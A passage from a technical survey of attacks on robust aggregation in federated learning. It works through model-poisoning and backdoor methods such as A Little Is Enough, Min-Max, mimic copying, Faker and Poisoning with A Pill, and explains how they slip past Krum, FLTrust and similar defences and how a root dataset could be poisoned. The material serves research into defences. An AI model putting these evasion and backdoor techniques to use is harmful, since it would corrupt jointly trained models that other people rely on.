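where $g$ is the true gradient and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of an honest update around it. With 51 clients and 12 attackers, the typical noise in an honest update must be less than about 1/23 of the length of the gradient. With seven clients and two attackers it must be less than about 1/7, and the honest updates in the example are nearly twice as noisy as that.

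### Hiding within the honest spread

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, worked out how far attackers can move from the honest average before a robust rule drops them. They treat each parameter separately and assume that honest values follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For 50 clients with 24 attackers, the calculation goes like this:

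1. A majority of 50 is 26, so the attackers need two honest clients on their side.
2. They look for a shift $z$ at which two of the 26 honest clients will probably lie even further out. The other 24 must lie below it, a fraction of 24/26 = 0.923, and the normal distribution gives $z \approx 1.43$.
3. All 24 attackers send $\mu + 1.43\sigma$. In sorted order there are now 24 honest values, 24 copies of the attackers' value and two more honest values. The median is the attackers' value, and a rule that keeps whatever is near the median keeps the attackers.

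The first version of the paper gives 1.75 for the same case, because it divides by all 50 clients: (50 − 2)/50 = 0.96. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) divides by the honest clients only, as does one of the NeurIPS reviews of *A Little Is Enough* (2019). Counting only honest clients seems right, since the attackers' values don't follow the distribution. At a shift of 1.75, only about one honest client would be expected further out, and the attack needs two. The difference matters little for the experiments, which used shifts of at most 1.5.

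The attackers don't need to see anyone else's update if all clients hold similar data, because they can estimate $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from their own. (One reviewer complained that the submission didn't say whether the attackers in the experiments had actually done this.)

Baruch and colleagues designed the shift for the trimmed mean and found experimentally that it also works against Krum. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the model has $d$ parameters and honest values vary independently in each. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about $2d\sigma^2$, because both contain noise. An update that equals the honest mean plus $z\sigma$ in every parameter has no noise, so its squared distance from an honest update is about $(1+z^2)d\sigma^2$. For any $z$ below 1, it is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another. This holds even with a single attacker, and more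 attackers sending the same update widen the margin. With 51 clients, 12 attackers and $z=1$, an honest update scores about $74d\sigma^2$ and an attacker's about $52d\sigma^2$.

The attacker could instead put the whole deviation into one parameter. In a model with a million parameters, it could move one of them by 1,000 standard deviations and be no further from the honest updates than they are from one another. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault described this weakness in 2018 and proposed a rule called Bulyan to fix it. Bulyan runs Krum repeatedly to collect $n-2f$ candidates, then applies a trimmed mean to them. This removes an extreme value in one parameter but still lets through small shifts in every parameter.

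Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 51 clients and a small network that reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. In one experiment, 20% of the clients shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. In another, 24% tried to plant a backdoor triggered by a bright square in the corner of an image, while keeping their shifts within 0.2 standard deviations.

| Rule | Loss of accuracy from the shift | Backdoor images misclassified as intended |
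| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 28% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% |

The losses must be relative to 59.6%, so Krum's accuracy fell to about 20% on a ten-class task. Even with 5% attackers, it fell by a third.

The plain average did best in both columns. It dilutes the shift, as the influence formula predicts, while the selection rules give the attackers more weight than their share of the clients. In Bulyan's first stage, 12 attackers among 51 clients can become nearly half of the candidates it keeps. The plain average is still unsafe, because a client that sends −43 controls it. When Baruch and colleagues allowed a bigger deviation on MNIST, the backdoor worked on 100% of images under plain averaging.

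An attacker can also exploit honest updates that vary enough for some to point in the wrong direction. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives a small example with three honest gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and two attackers that send −4 and −2. The honest mean is 0.1, but the median of all five values is −0.1. The median is within the honest range, as intended, yet the model still takes a step backwards. Against Krum, all attackers send the honest mean multiplied by a small negative number. Their updates form a tight cluster near zero, and if the honest updates are scattered widely enough, Krum picks from the cluster and the model moves slowly backwards.

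### Attacks that search for the largest shift

Fang and colleagues turned the choice of shift into an optimisation problem. The attackers average the honest updates they can see, note the sign of each parameter, and send the opposite signs multiplied by a number $\gamma$. They look for a large $\gamma$ that the server's rule will still accept. In tests on four datasets, the attack substantially raised the error rates of models trained with four supposedly robust methods. Fang and colleagues also adapted two existing defences against data poisoning and found that one worked well in some cases but neither was good enough in others.

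In *Manipulating the Byzantine*, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) choose the direction based on the data and search harder for the largest $\gamma$. The attacker doesn't need to know the rule to use their Min-Max attack. It takes the largest $\gamma$ that keeps the attacker's update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. A distance-based rule then has no good basis for dropping the attacker's update unless it also drops some honest clients.

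Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report that their attacks reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 60 times as much as earlier ones. The upper end may come from cases where the earlier attack did almost nothing, so the ratio is a better measure of progress in attacks than of absolute damage. They also propose a defence, divide-and-conquer, which they found 2.5 to 12 times more resilient than existing rules.

Stronger attacks than these may be possible. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) observe in *PoisonedFL* that earlier attacks keep malicious clients' updates consistent within a round but not across rounds, so some of the damage cancels out over the course of training.

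### Pushing honest clients out

The attackers described so far try to get themselves selected. Attackers can also try to get honest clients dropped, and uneven data across clients already causes some honest clients to be dropped.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, start with a case that has no attackers. Suppose half the clients, give or take one, have an update of +1 and the others have −1. The mean is about 0, but Krum and the median return either +1 or −1. Both values come from honest clients, but neither is a good result because no single client represents the whole population. If the rule picks an update from the same group every round, the model never learns from the other group.

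They then propose the mimic attack, in which every attacker copies the update of the same honest client. Suppose four honest clients send +1 and five send −1, so the median is −1. If two attackers copy one of the +1 clients, there are six updates of +1 and five of −1, and the median jumps to +1. The mean moves only from −0.11 to 0.09. No filter can identify the attackers' updates as abnormal, because each is identical to an honest client's update.

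On a shared keyboard model, attackers could copy the updates of someone who writes in the majority language. The rule would then keep ignoring speakers of a rare language, whose updates would look even more like outliers. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that attackers may see the other clients' updates, which is a strong assumption in practice. An attacker without that access could presumably collect ordinary data like the majority's and train on it as instructed.

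They tested both situations on MNIST. The runs without attackers had 20 clients, and some digits were much rarer than others. The mimic runs had 25 clients, five of them attackers, and all digits were equally common. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Rule | No attack, similar data | No attack, uneven data | Mimic, similar data | Mimic, uneven data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |
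| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 37.3 |
| Median | 97.7 | 80.4 | 90.8 | 64.3 |
| Geometric median | 98.6 | 82.6 | 92.9 | 78.9 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

(The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. Centred clipping starts from a guess at the average and adds the mean of all deviations from it, after shortening the long ones.)

Karimireddy and colleagues say that the three rules that failed in the second column learned only the two or three most common digits. Nobody was attacking, so the rules themselves excluded a minority of the data. The last column shows the extra damage from five copycats. Centred clipping probably did much better because it gives no client a weight of zero.

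Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the rules with no attack present. Krum reached 46.9% accuracy, against 86.6% for the plain average, while the median lost only a little. Some of Krum's gap may come from training on one noisy update per round rather than from excluding any particular group. But how much a rule discards clearly matters, since Multi-Krum reached 86.2% and the trimmed mean lost no accuracy.

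The theory also allows for this kind of loss. For a slightly altered version of Krum with $f$ attackers among $n$ clients, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that the squared error is at most $6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ times the average squared spread of the honest updates. With no attackers the factor is still 6, so the guarantee is weak wherever honest clients differ a lot. The factor rises to 78 with 24 attackers among 50 clients.

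Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing as a repair. The server shuffles the updates, puts them into random buckets of $s$ each, averages each bucket, and runs Krum or the median on the averages. This mixes rare data with common data before the comparison, and the variance among honest buckets falls by a factor of $s$.

But one attacker spoils a whole bucket, so the attackers' fraction can also rise by a factor of $s$. With 25 clients and five attackers, buckets of two leave 13 averages, of which up to five (38%) are bad. Buckets of three leave nine averages, and up to five of those, a majority, are bad. Karimireddy and colleagues prove their guarantee for Krum only when fewer than a quarter of clients are attackers, and the bucket size in the theorem is that limit divided by the attackers' fraction, rounded down. With 20% attackers, this gives one client per bucket, which is the same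 as no bucketing. The median tolerates up to half, so it can use buckets of two. The server also needs a decent estimate of the attackers' fraction to choose $s$.

### One client, one vote

Federated ranking learning has clients send something like votes instead of updates made of arbitrary real numbers. All clients start with the same large network of random connections, whose strengths never change, and training decides which connections to keep. Each client ranks the connections in a layer from least to most useful on its own data. The server adds up the ranks and keeps the top $k$ per cent. A client can't send an oversized update, because it can only reorder the numbers from 1 to the number of connections.

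*Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack that gets around this, called Vulnerable Edge Manipulation. In a small version of the attack, the server keeps three of six connections. Four honest clients have already voted, and one attacker votes last.

| Connection | Honest total | After a fully reversed ranking | After a targeted ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
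| A | 22 | 23 | 27 |
| B | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| C | 15 | 18 | 16 |
| D | 13 | 17 | 19 |
| E | 9 | 14 | 12 |
| F | 5 | 11 | 7 |

If the attacker completely reverses the honest order, the server still keeps A, B and C. If the attacker instead ranks D first and C last, D replaces C. A full reversal mostly changes the ranks of A and F, but one vote can't change whether the server keeps either of them.

In general, $m$ attackers can reverse the order of two connections in a layer of $n$ connections if their totals differ by less than $m(n-1)$. The attackers estimate the honest totals from their own clean data or from the previous round's result. They then identify every connection they could move across the cut-off and search for the rankings that change those totals most.

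Gong and colleagues measure the damage as attack impact, the accuracy lost divided by the accuracy without an attack. A fall from 90% to 45% would be an impact of 50%. Their main set-up had 1,000 clients, 20% of them malicious, and the server drew 25 per round. The overall impact was 53.23%, or 3.7 times that of the other attacks they tried, which implies about 14% for those. The attack also beat a defence they had built specifically against it.

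The clients all held similar data, which the paper considers the hardest case for an attacker, and the attackers saw none of the honest clients' votes. But a fifth of the voting clients were malicious, which is a large share. With one malicious client among the 25 in a round, the attacker could target at most about 10% of connections, and with 40% malicious clients it could target all of them. The 10% figure doesn't measure how much accuracy would fall.

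### How many attackers are realistic?

In most of the experiments above, attackers control about a fifth of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues, who include both inventors of the Min-Max attack and two Google researchers, put the maximum share for large deployments at 0.1%.

They describe what an attacker would need to exceed that ceiling. To forge updates, the attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and break into them, rent a large undetected botnet, or compromise a popular app. The attacker would also need skilled engineers to keep the malicious code working as the target app changes, and a team that good could earn more from stolen logins or ransomware. An insider who controlled a tenth of the clients could probably take over the server as well, and then no aggregation rule would help.

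In their experiments, robust rules lost less than 1% of accuracy in most settings when 1% of clients were attackers, already a larger share than they think practical. Simple clipping protected as well as the elaborate rules. On CIFAR-10, forged updates from 0.01% of clients lowered accuracy under plain averaging from 86.6% to 82.9%. Krum reached only 46.9% without any attack, so an operator who switched to it out of caution would lose more accuracy than the attack would have taken away.

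The argument is convincing for a billion phones whose maker vets the accounts, but the 0.1% ceiling comes from surveys and discussions among experts, not from a count of compromised devices. The tests also predate *PoisonedFL*, and if earlier attacks partly cancelled themselves out, the tests understate what a small group can do over many rounds. More recent work hasn't settled the matter. Gong and colleagues still assumed 20% in 2025. *XFED*, from 2026, has attackers who don't collude, so they don't need to coordinate, but they still have to pay for the phones.

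The argument from cost is weaker for small systems. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that data poisoning had no effect in federations of up to a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals, even with plain averaging. They dismiss forged updates there because the members sign contracts and maintain their software professionally, but they didn't test that judgement. An attacker who breaks into one hospital in a federation of ten controls 10% of the clients, and one compromised agent in a vote of five controls 20% of the votes.

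## Weights from agreement with a trusted reference

Selection rules compare clients only with one another, so a server that uses them can't tell an honest cluster from an equally tight malicious one. In *FLTrust*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) attribute this to the server having no update it can trust. They give the server a small set of clean examples, called the root dataset, which it uses to compute an update that no client has touched.

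### How FLTrust sets the weights

1. Before training starts, the operator collects the root dataset, by default 100 labelled examples.
2. In each round, client $i$ trains as usual and sends its update $g_i$. The server trains the same model on the root dataset and gets the reference update $g_0$.
3. The server computes the cosine of the angle between the two, $c_i = \frac{g_i \cdot g_0}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|}$. This is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The client's trust score is $c_i$, or zero if $c_i$ is negative.
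4. The server stretches or shrinks each update to the length of the reference: $\bar g_i = \frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\, g_i$.
5. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score:

$$g = \frac{\sum_i \max(0,c_i)\,\bar g_i}{\sum_i \max(0,c_i)}$$

The formula doesn't use declared data sizes, so a client gains nothing by inflating them. The server also computes the scores from scratch each round, so a client's past behaviour doesn't affect its current score.

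Cao and colleagues removed the steps one at a time to find out what each contributes. They used MNIST with uneven data and 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The table gives error rates in per cent. Fang and colleagues optimised the Trim attack against the trimmed mean, and the scaled backdoor multiplies a backdoored update by 100.

| Variant | No attack | Trim attack | Scaled backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
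| Full FLTrust | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Negative scores kept | 28 | 90 | 94 |
| No rescaling | 5 | 8 | 94 |
| Server's own update added to the average | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Server trains alone on the root dataset | 21 | – | – |

Negative scores do harm because they shrink the total that the server divides by. Suppose eight honest clients each have a cosine of 0.4 with the reference, and two attackers send its exact reverse. The scores add up to 3.2 − 2 = 1.2, and the model moves 2.7 reference lengths forward instead of the 0.4 it would move without the attackers. With a slightly different mix of clients, the total is close to zero and the step can be arbitrarily large. Setting negative scores to zero prevents this.

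Rescaling stops attackers from gaining influence by sending large updates, as the last column shows. It also enlarges short updates, which Cao and colleagues want because they expect short updates to come mostly from honest clients. In their tests, this enlargement made a difference of at most one percentage point. However, a client that has barely trained also has its update stretched to full length, and only a low cosine similarity would reduce that update's influence.

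### What a cosine leaves free

A cosine measures how closely an update's direction matches the reference, but not which way the update deviates from it. The network in the MNIST tests has about 140,000 parameters, so an update can deviate in about 140,000 independent directions at right angles to the reference.

Suppose there are ten clients and the reference has length 1. Eight honest clients each have a cosine of 0.4 with the reference. Two attackers choose a cosine of 0.5, which leaves each of them a component of $\sqrt{1-0.5^2} \approx 0.87$ perpendicular to the reference. They point these components in the same direction every round.

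The scores add up to 8 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.5 = 4.2, so the attackers hold 1/4.2 ≈ 0.24 of the weight, more than their 0.20 share of the headcount. In each round they push the model 0.24 × 0.87 ≈ 0.21 in the direction they chose. Progress along the reference is (8 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.5²)/4.2 ≈ 0.42, so the model moves about half as far sideways as it does forward. Without the attackers, progress would have been 0.40, so a server that monitors agreement with its reference would see a slight improvement.

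The attackers can vary their cosine:

| Attackers' cosine | Attackers' weight share | Sideways push per round | Progress along the reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.58 |

They do most damage at about 0.65, where they agree with the reference much better than honest clients do.

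The example assumes that the honest clients' sideways parts cancel out over many rounds. Each is 0.92 long, longer than the attackers'. If they are independent, the eight together move the model about 0.25 per round in a random direction. These random steps add up to only about 2.5 after 100 rounds, while the attackers' steps add up to 21.

That assumption may overstate what the attackers can achieve. If their direction raises the loss on honest clients' data, honest updates will start to oppose it, and an average opposing component of 0.27 is enough to stop the drift. The gap should therefore matter most for directions that honest data hardly constrain, such as the model's response to a backdoor trigger that appears in no honest image.

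### The adaptive attack in the FLTrust paper

Cao and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the reference update, every honest update and the aggregation rule. They put FLTrust's formula into Fang and colleagues' framework, which searches for the malicious updates that push the aggregated update furthest against its normal direction. Because the formula is hard to differentiate, the attacker adds a small random vector to a malicious update and adjusts the update depending on whether the damage grows. The search starts from the Trim attack and tries 100 random vectors per malicious client in each round.

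On six datasets with 20% of clients malicious, FLTrust's error rate was at most 4 percentage points above that of plain averaging without an attack. Under the same attack on CIFAR-10, the error rate was 20% for FLTrust, 82% for the median and 58% for Krum. FLTrust still did about as well as unattacked averaging when 40% to 60% of clients were malicious, depending on the dataset.

But the search didn't improve on the plain Trim attack it started from. FLTrust had the same error rate under the adaptive attack and the Trim attack, to two decimal places, on all six datasets. The search did work when the server added its own update to the average, driving the error to 94%. Still, a hundred random probes cover very little of a space with 140,000 dimensions. The search also starts over in every round and doesn't keep to one direction the way the attackers in the ten-client example do. Cao and colleagues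 acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

They also prove that the final model stays within a bounded distance of the best one, however many clients are malicious. The proof requires a strongly convex loss (roughly, a bowl with one lowest point), a condition on the learning rate, and a root dataset drawn from the same distribution as the clients' data. The bound guarantees little when every client is malicious. If they all send updates at almost a right angle to the reference, their scores are tiny but positive. The server divides each score by the total, so tiny scores have the same effect as large ones, and the model takes a full-length step sideways. If the loss is a round bowl and the reference points straight at the bottom, such steps never bring the model closer to the bottom.

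### Attacks that shape the similarity score

*Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?* (Wang, Hu and Zou, 2023) describes an attack called Faker, which exploits the fact that very different models can have the same similarity score. The attacker trains an honest model, then multiplies its parameters by different factors, chosen to keep the similarity high while changing the parameters as much as possible. To save computation, the attacker sorts the parameters into groups and uses one factor per group.

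Suppose a model has four parameters and the reference update is (1, 1, 1, 1). An attacker whose honest update is also (1, 1, 1, 1) could send (3, 1, 1, −1) instead. This triples one entry and reverses the sign of another, yet its cosine similarity with the reference is 0.58, higher than the honest clients' 0.4 in the earlier example.

Wang and colleagues tested Faker on seven datasets and eight defences. They report that it reduced accuracy by 1.1 to 9 times as much as two established attacks, even with a single malicious client who knew only its own model and the defence in use, and that one attack in one round could be enough. The one-round result is hard to reconcile with FLTrust's limits on weight and length. If 99 honest clients each have a cosine of 0.4, a lone attacker can't hold more than 2.5% of the weight, and its update can't be longer than any other client's. The result is easier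 to believe for rules that can select a single update. It is also hard to judge absolute damage from these ratios, as it is from those of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr.

They propose that the server compute the similarity on a random subset of the parameters, which the attacker can't predict. In the four-parameter example, a server that checked only the last two would get a cosine of zero. Wang and colleagues found this effective against Faker. It would probably be less effective against a sideways push spread evenly over all parameters, since the cosine on any large random subset would then be about the same as on the whole set.

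Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning with A Pill*, concentrate the damage in a small part of the network. Their method, which they add to existing attacks, has three stages:

1. **Choose the pill.** The attacker selects a thin path through the network, with one neuron or channel in each layer until the last two. It starts at random and follows the strongest connections. In the network they used for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), the path contains about 280 of some 140,000 weights.
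2. **Poison it.** The attacker runs an existing attack, but keeps only the changes to the pill.
3. **Hide it.** The attacker averages the updates that its compromised clients would honestly have sent, and inserts the pill into this average. It gradually cuts the pill's connections to the rest of the network. Then it shrinks the pill and enlarges the remainder until the whole update is as similar to the honest average as the best of its clients' honest updates, and finally adjusts the length.

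The averaging in the third stage helps the attacker because it removes much of the noise in individual updates. Suppose two honest updates typically have a cosine similarity of 0.4 and the reference is about as noisy as one of them. The average of ten honest updates then has a cosine similarity of about 0.59 with the reference. An attacker with ten clients can mix a malicious component into this average, almost three quarters as long as the resulting update, and still match the honest clients' 0.4 without knowing the reference.

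Guo and colleagues made a fifth of the clients malicious, out of 50 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 30 on CIFAR-10. The table gives FLTrust's error rates, in per cent, before and after they added the pill, when all clients held similar data.

| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 | 11 | 48 |
| Reversed update | 6 → 9 | 11 → 12 | 47 → 88 |
| Trim attack | 7 → 11 | 11 → 58 | 50 → 87 |
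| Krum attack | 6 → 8 | 11 → 16 | 54 → 89 |
| Min-Max | 8 → 11 | 11 → 30 | 50 → 71 |

On CIFAR-10, three of the four attacks left the model little better than random guessing, which would be wrong 90% of the time. On Fashion-MNIST, the Trim attack with a pill did almost as much damage to FLTrust as to plain averaging (58% against 62%). Without the pill, the attacks often sent updates more than 90° from the reference, and those updates scored zero. With it, the malicious updates were about as close to the reference in angle as honest ones, or closer, so they got as much weight or more. The attackers had about a fifth of the weight and ruined the model by pushing it in directions that the score doesn't measure.

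The pill had little effect on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST with similar data, the worst error was 14% when only 10% of clients were malicious. Guo and colleagues tried six patterns for changing the pill during training and reported the most effective one for each case, which somewhat overstates the attack's strength. Against a stricter defence they built, which combined distance with cosine similarity, the Trim attack with a pill still raised the error from 11% to 63%.

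### Attackers who don't aim at the score

FLTrust does much better when attackers only train on bad data. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) tested this in *Federated Art Chase*, a summer school tutorial in which ten clients fine-tuned a sketch-recognition model. The clients trained only the last layer, which has 12,810 parameters. In the backdoor attack, malicious clients added a trigger to some of their images and labelled them as donuts. The attack succeeds when the model classifies another image with the trigger as a donut.

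| Malicious clients | Weight under plain averaging | Weight under FLTrust | Backdoor success, plain averaging | Backdoor success, FLTrust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 10 | 9.8% | 5.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 34.3% | 18.2% | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| 5 of 10 | 50.1% | 26.6% | 31.3% | 4.0% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% |

In this attack and a label-flipping attack, honest clients had average trust scores between 0.38 and 0.43, and malicious clients between 0.16 and 0.29. No client scored zero in any round, so FLTrust never excluded anyone. It only halved the attackers' weight, but backdoor success fell by a factor of 8 to 12. Perifanis and Pavlidis attribute part of this drop to the rescaling. Another likely reason is that success rises steeply with weight, so halving the attackers' weight reduced their success by much more than half. Under plain averaging, attackers had almost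 no success with 9.8% of the weight but a lot with 34.3%.

Backdoor success stayed near zero until every client was malicious, but Perifanis and Pavlidis tested no proportion of malicious clients between half and all. With half the clients malicious, it was still rising when training stopped, from 3.0% at round 40 to 4.0% at round 50. They ran each configuration once. Most importantly, the attackers followed the training procedure, so 0.16 to 0.29 is what an attacker gets without trying to raise its score.

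In the label-flipping runs, malicious clients' cosine scores were highest, at 0.29, in the run where they had relabelled the smallest share of their data of any run with several attackers. Their updates were mostly normal, which raises the cosine score. Even when all clients were malicious, they scored about 0.25 or slightly less, because most of each client's data was clean.

In *FoggyTrust*, Rassou and Gonzalez (2026) found that FLTrust did worse against attacks it had withstood in its own paper. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust's accuracy fell from 53% to 32% under the Krum attack and to 33% under the Trim attack, although neither attack targets FLTrust. Their starting accuracy was far below the 82% in the original paper, which they couldn't reproduce. Guo and colleagues also started from about 52%, but the same two attacks without a pill lowered their accuracy by only 2 to 6 percentage points. FLTrust's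 resistance to standard attacks on harder tasks therefore seems to depend on training details that these papers don't establish.

### The root dataset as a target

These experiments all give the server a good reference. In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues drew the root dataset at random from the clients' pooled clean data, then removed those examples from the clients. A real server can't do this, because it never sees the clients' data. Perifanis and Pavlidis drew their root dataset from the same distribution as their test images, and acknowledge that this favours the defence.

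Cao and colleagues tested what happens when the root dataset contains too much of one class. The table gives error rates in per cent. All tests used uneven data, and 20% of clients were malicious in the tests with an attack.

| Share of root data from one class | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, adaptive attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (balanced) | 5 | 6 | 18 | 20 |
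| 40% | 6 | 8 | 18 | 27 |
| 60% | 8 | 13 | 21 | 68 |
| 80% | 11 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 100% | 80 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

An operator may not notice the bias until someone attacks. On CIFAR-10 with 60% of the root data from one class, the model loses only 3 percentage points of accuracy without an attack, but an adaptive attack raises the error to 68%.

A biased reference probably increases the attackers' weight by lowering honest scores. If the honest clients' cosine in the ten-client example falls from 0.4 to 0.1 while the two attackers keep theirs at 0.5, the attackers' weight share rises from 24% to 56%. The attackers only need to make their updates follow the biased reference, which an attacker with full knowledge can do.

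### One reference per group

FoggyTrust is designed for clients whose data differ too much for a single reference. Rassou and Gonzalez group clients with similar data, such as people in the same region. Each group has its own intermediate server (a fog node), which runs FLTrust with a root dataset typical of that group. A central server then combines the groups' results, using plain averaging in the basic version.

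The tests used ten groups of ten clients. On CIFAR-10, the method raised accuracy under the Krum attack from FLTrust's 32% to 48%, and under the Trim attack from 33% to 52%. Under label flipping it did worse than FLTrust, with 50.0% against 52.8%, and two versions with more elaborate central averaging also scored below FLTrust. On Fashion-MNIST the method was behind by only 0.3 percentage points, which could be noise.

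Rassou and Gonzalez explain that updates trained on wrong labels still look plausible, and that a fog node with ten clients has less room for error than a server with a hundred. Small groups are also easier to take over. If 100 clients, 20 of them attackers, are split at random into groups of ten, there is about a one in four chance that attackers make up at least half of some group. An attacker who can choose which 20 clients to compromise could fill two groups and control a fifth of the final average, which is computed without trust scores.

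The design also needs ten root datasets. When Rassou and Gonzalez split the usual 100 examples among the groups, ten to each, MNIST accuracy without an attack fell from 96% to 79%. Cao and colleagues found that 100 examples were enough for a single reference on MNIST, and that using up to 500 brought only slight gains.

More references don't help if the data within each group is mixed. Rassou and Gonzalez tested wildlife photographs from three African nature reserves, with one group per reserve. Light, weather and camera position vary a lot within each group. The Trim attack lowered FLTrust's accuracy from 64% to 43% and FoggyTrust's from 65% to 60%. Plain averaging was the most accurate method with and without attacks, so adding trust scores reduced accuracy on this data, though the run lasted only 200 rounds.

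### Who supplies the reference

An attacker could also poison the root dataset directly. Cao and colleagues concede that FLTrust may fail in that case, which they say could happen if the operator collects the data from the internet or an insider tampers with it. They didn't test either scenario. The dataset's small size makes it easy to check by hand, but it also means that each corrupted example has more influence. In a root dataset of 100 examples, ten corrupted ones make up a tenth of the data the server uses to judge every client.

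Poisoned root data can't enter the model directly, because FLTrust leaves the server's own update out of the average. (The version in *Federated Art Chase* applies the server's update alone when every client scores zero.) The attacker therefore also needs malicious clients to send updates in the direction that the poisoned reference favours. Suppose the poisoning turns the reference by 45° towards the attackers' chosen direction. In the ten-client example, honest cosines fall from 0.4 to 0.28, while the two attackers can now score 0.71 with updates that point entirely in their chosen direction. They get 38% of the weight and push the model 0.38 per round in that direction, and progress along the old reference falls to 0.25. The reference also sets the length of every update, so poison that lengthens it makes every step larger.

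Cao and colleagues suggest that the operator collect the data itself, giving the example of Google employees typing on the company's keyboard app. Perifanis and Pavlidis propose keeping some of the data used to train the model before the federated stage. Both options prevent clients from accessing the reference data, though an insider still can. Neither ensures that the data represents the clients. Employees of one company don't write like everyone who uses its keyboard, and data from before deployment may lack what the operator hoped to learn from clients. Honest users whose language differs most from the root dataset would get the lowest scores, and an attacker who trains on ordinary examples of the reference language would score higher than them.

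## Weights from measured contribution

FLTrust checks which way an update points. A server with clean data of its own can also apply the update and see whether the model gets better. Zeno, one of the schemes that Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) examine in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, does roughly this. The server tries each client's update $u_k$ on the current model $w$ and computes

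$$s_k = L(w) - L(w+u_k) - \rho\,\|u_k\|^2$$

where $L$ is the average loss (a measure of error) on validation data and $\rho$ sets a penalty for size. It then drops as many of the lowest scorers as it expects attackers, and averages the rest. With $\rho = 0.01$, an update of length 1 that lowers the loss by 0.08 scores 0.07. An update of length 3 that lowers it by 0.09 scores zero.

To pass, an attacker has to lower the validation loss. This requirement rules out reversed gradients and most crude damage, but not changes that the validation examples don't test, such as a response to a backdoor trigger that none of them contains.

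### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

Zeno tests each update alone, so it can't tell whether two clients bring the same improvement. Suppose clients A and B hold nearly the same data, while C holds a little data of a kind that neither has. The server measures how many percentage points of accuracy each combination adds to the model:

| Clients included | Gain |
| --- | --- |
| A alone, or B alone | 10 |
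| C alone | 6 |
| A and B | 12 |
| A and C, or B and C | 16 |
| All three | 18 |

A client's leave-one-out score is how much the group's gain falls when that client is removed. Without A, the gain falls from 18 to 16, so A scores 2, as does B. Without C, it falls to 12, so C scores 6.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages a client's added gain over every order in which the clients could join. There are six orders here. A adds 10 whenever it joins before B, which happens in three of them, and 2 whenever it joins after B. Its average is 6. B's is also 6, and C adds 6 in every order. For $K$ clients, with $v(S)$ the gain from a set $S$, the formula is

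$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)}{\binom{K-1}{|S|}}$$

If the server turned these scores into weights, C's weight before any attack would be 23% under solo performance, 60% under leave-one-out and 33% under the Shapley value.

Pejo and colleagues note that the Shapley value is the only scheme with all four of the following fairness properties. Scores add up to the total gain, clients with the same effect get the same score, a client that never changes anything gets zero, and when two gains are added together, each client's score is the sum of its scores for the separate gains. The second property matters for security because a good copy of another client's update scores as high as the original. The copy also lowers the original client's score. Without the copier B, the original client A would score 10 under either method. With B present, A scores 6 under Shapley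 and 2 under leave-one-out.

Computing the Shapley value exactly takes 7 measurements for three clients, 1,023 for ten and more than $10^{15}$ for fifty. Practical versions combine the updates from a single round instead of retraining, sample some of the orders, and skip rounds in which the model barely improved.

### One score for weight and payment

An operator who knows how much each client helped can give the more helpful clients more weight and pay them more. Payment matters when the clients are companies. Pejo and colleagues mention MELLODDY, a drug-discovery project in which competing pharmaceutical firms trained models together. Banks that build a commercial model together could split the profit by contribution.

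Two schemes, GDR and RFFL, use the contribution score to weight clients in the aggregation. Each client's weight is a running average of its scores, $r_i^t = \alpha r_i^{t-1} + (1-\alpha)e_i^t$, where $e_i^t$ is its score in round $t$ and $\alpha$ sets how much the past counts. A client that fakes its contribution therefore gains influence over the aggregate as well as money.

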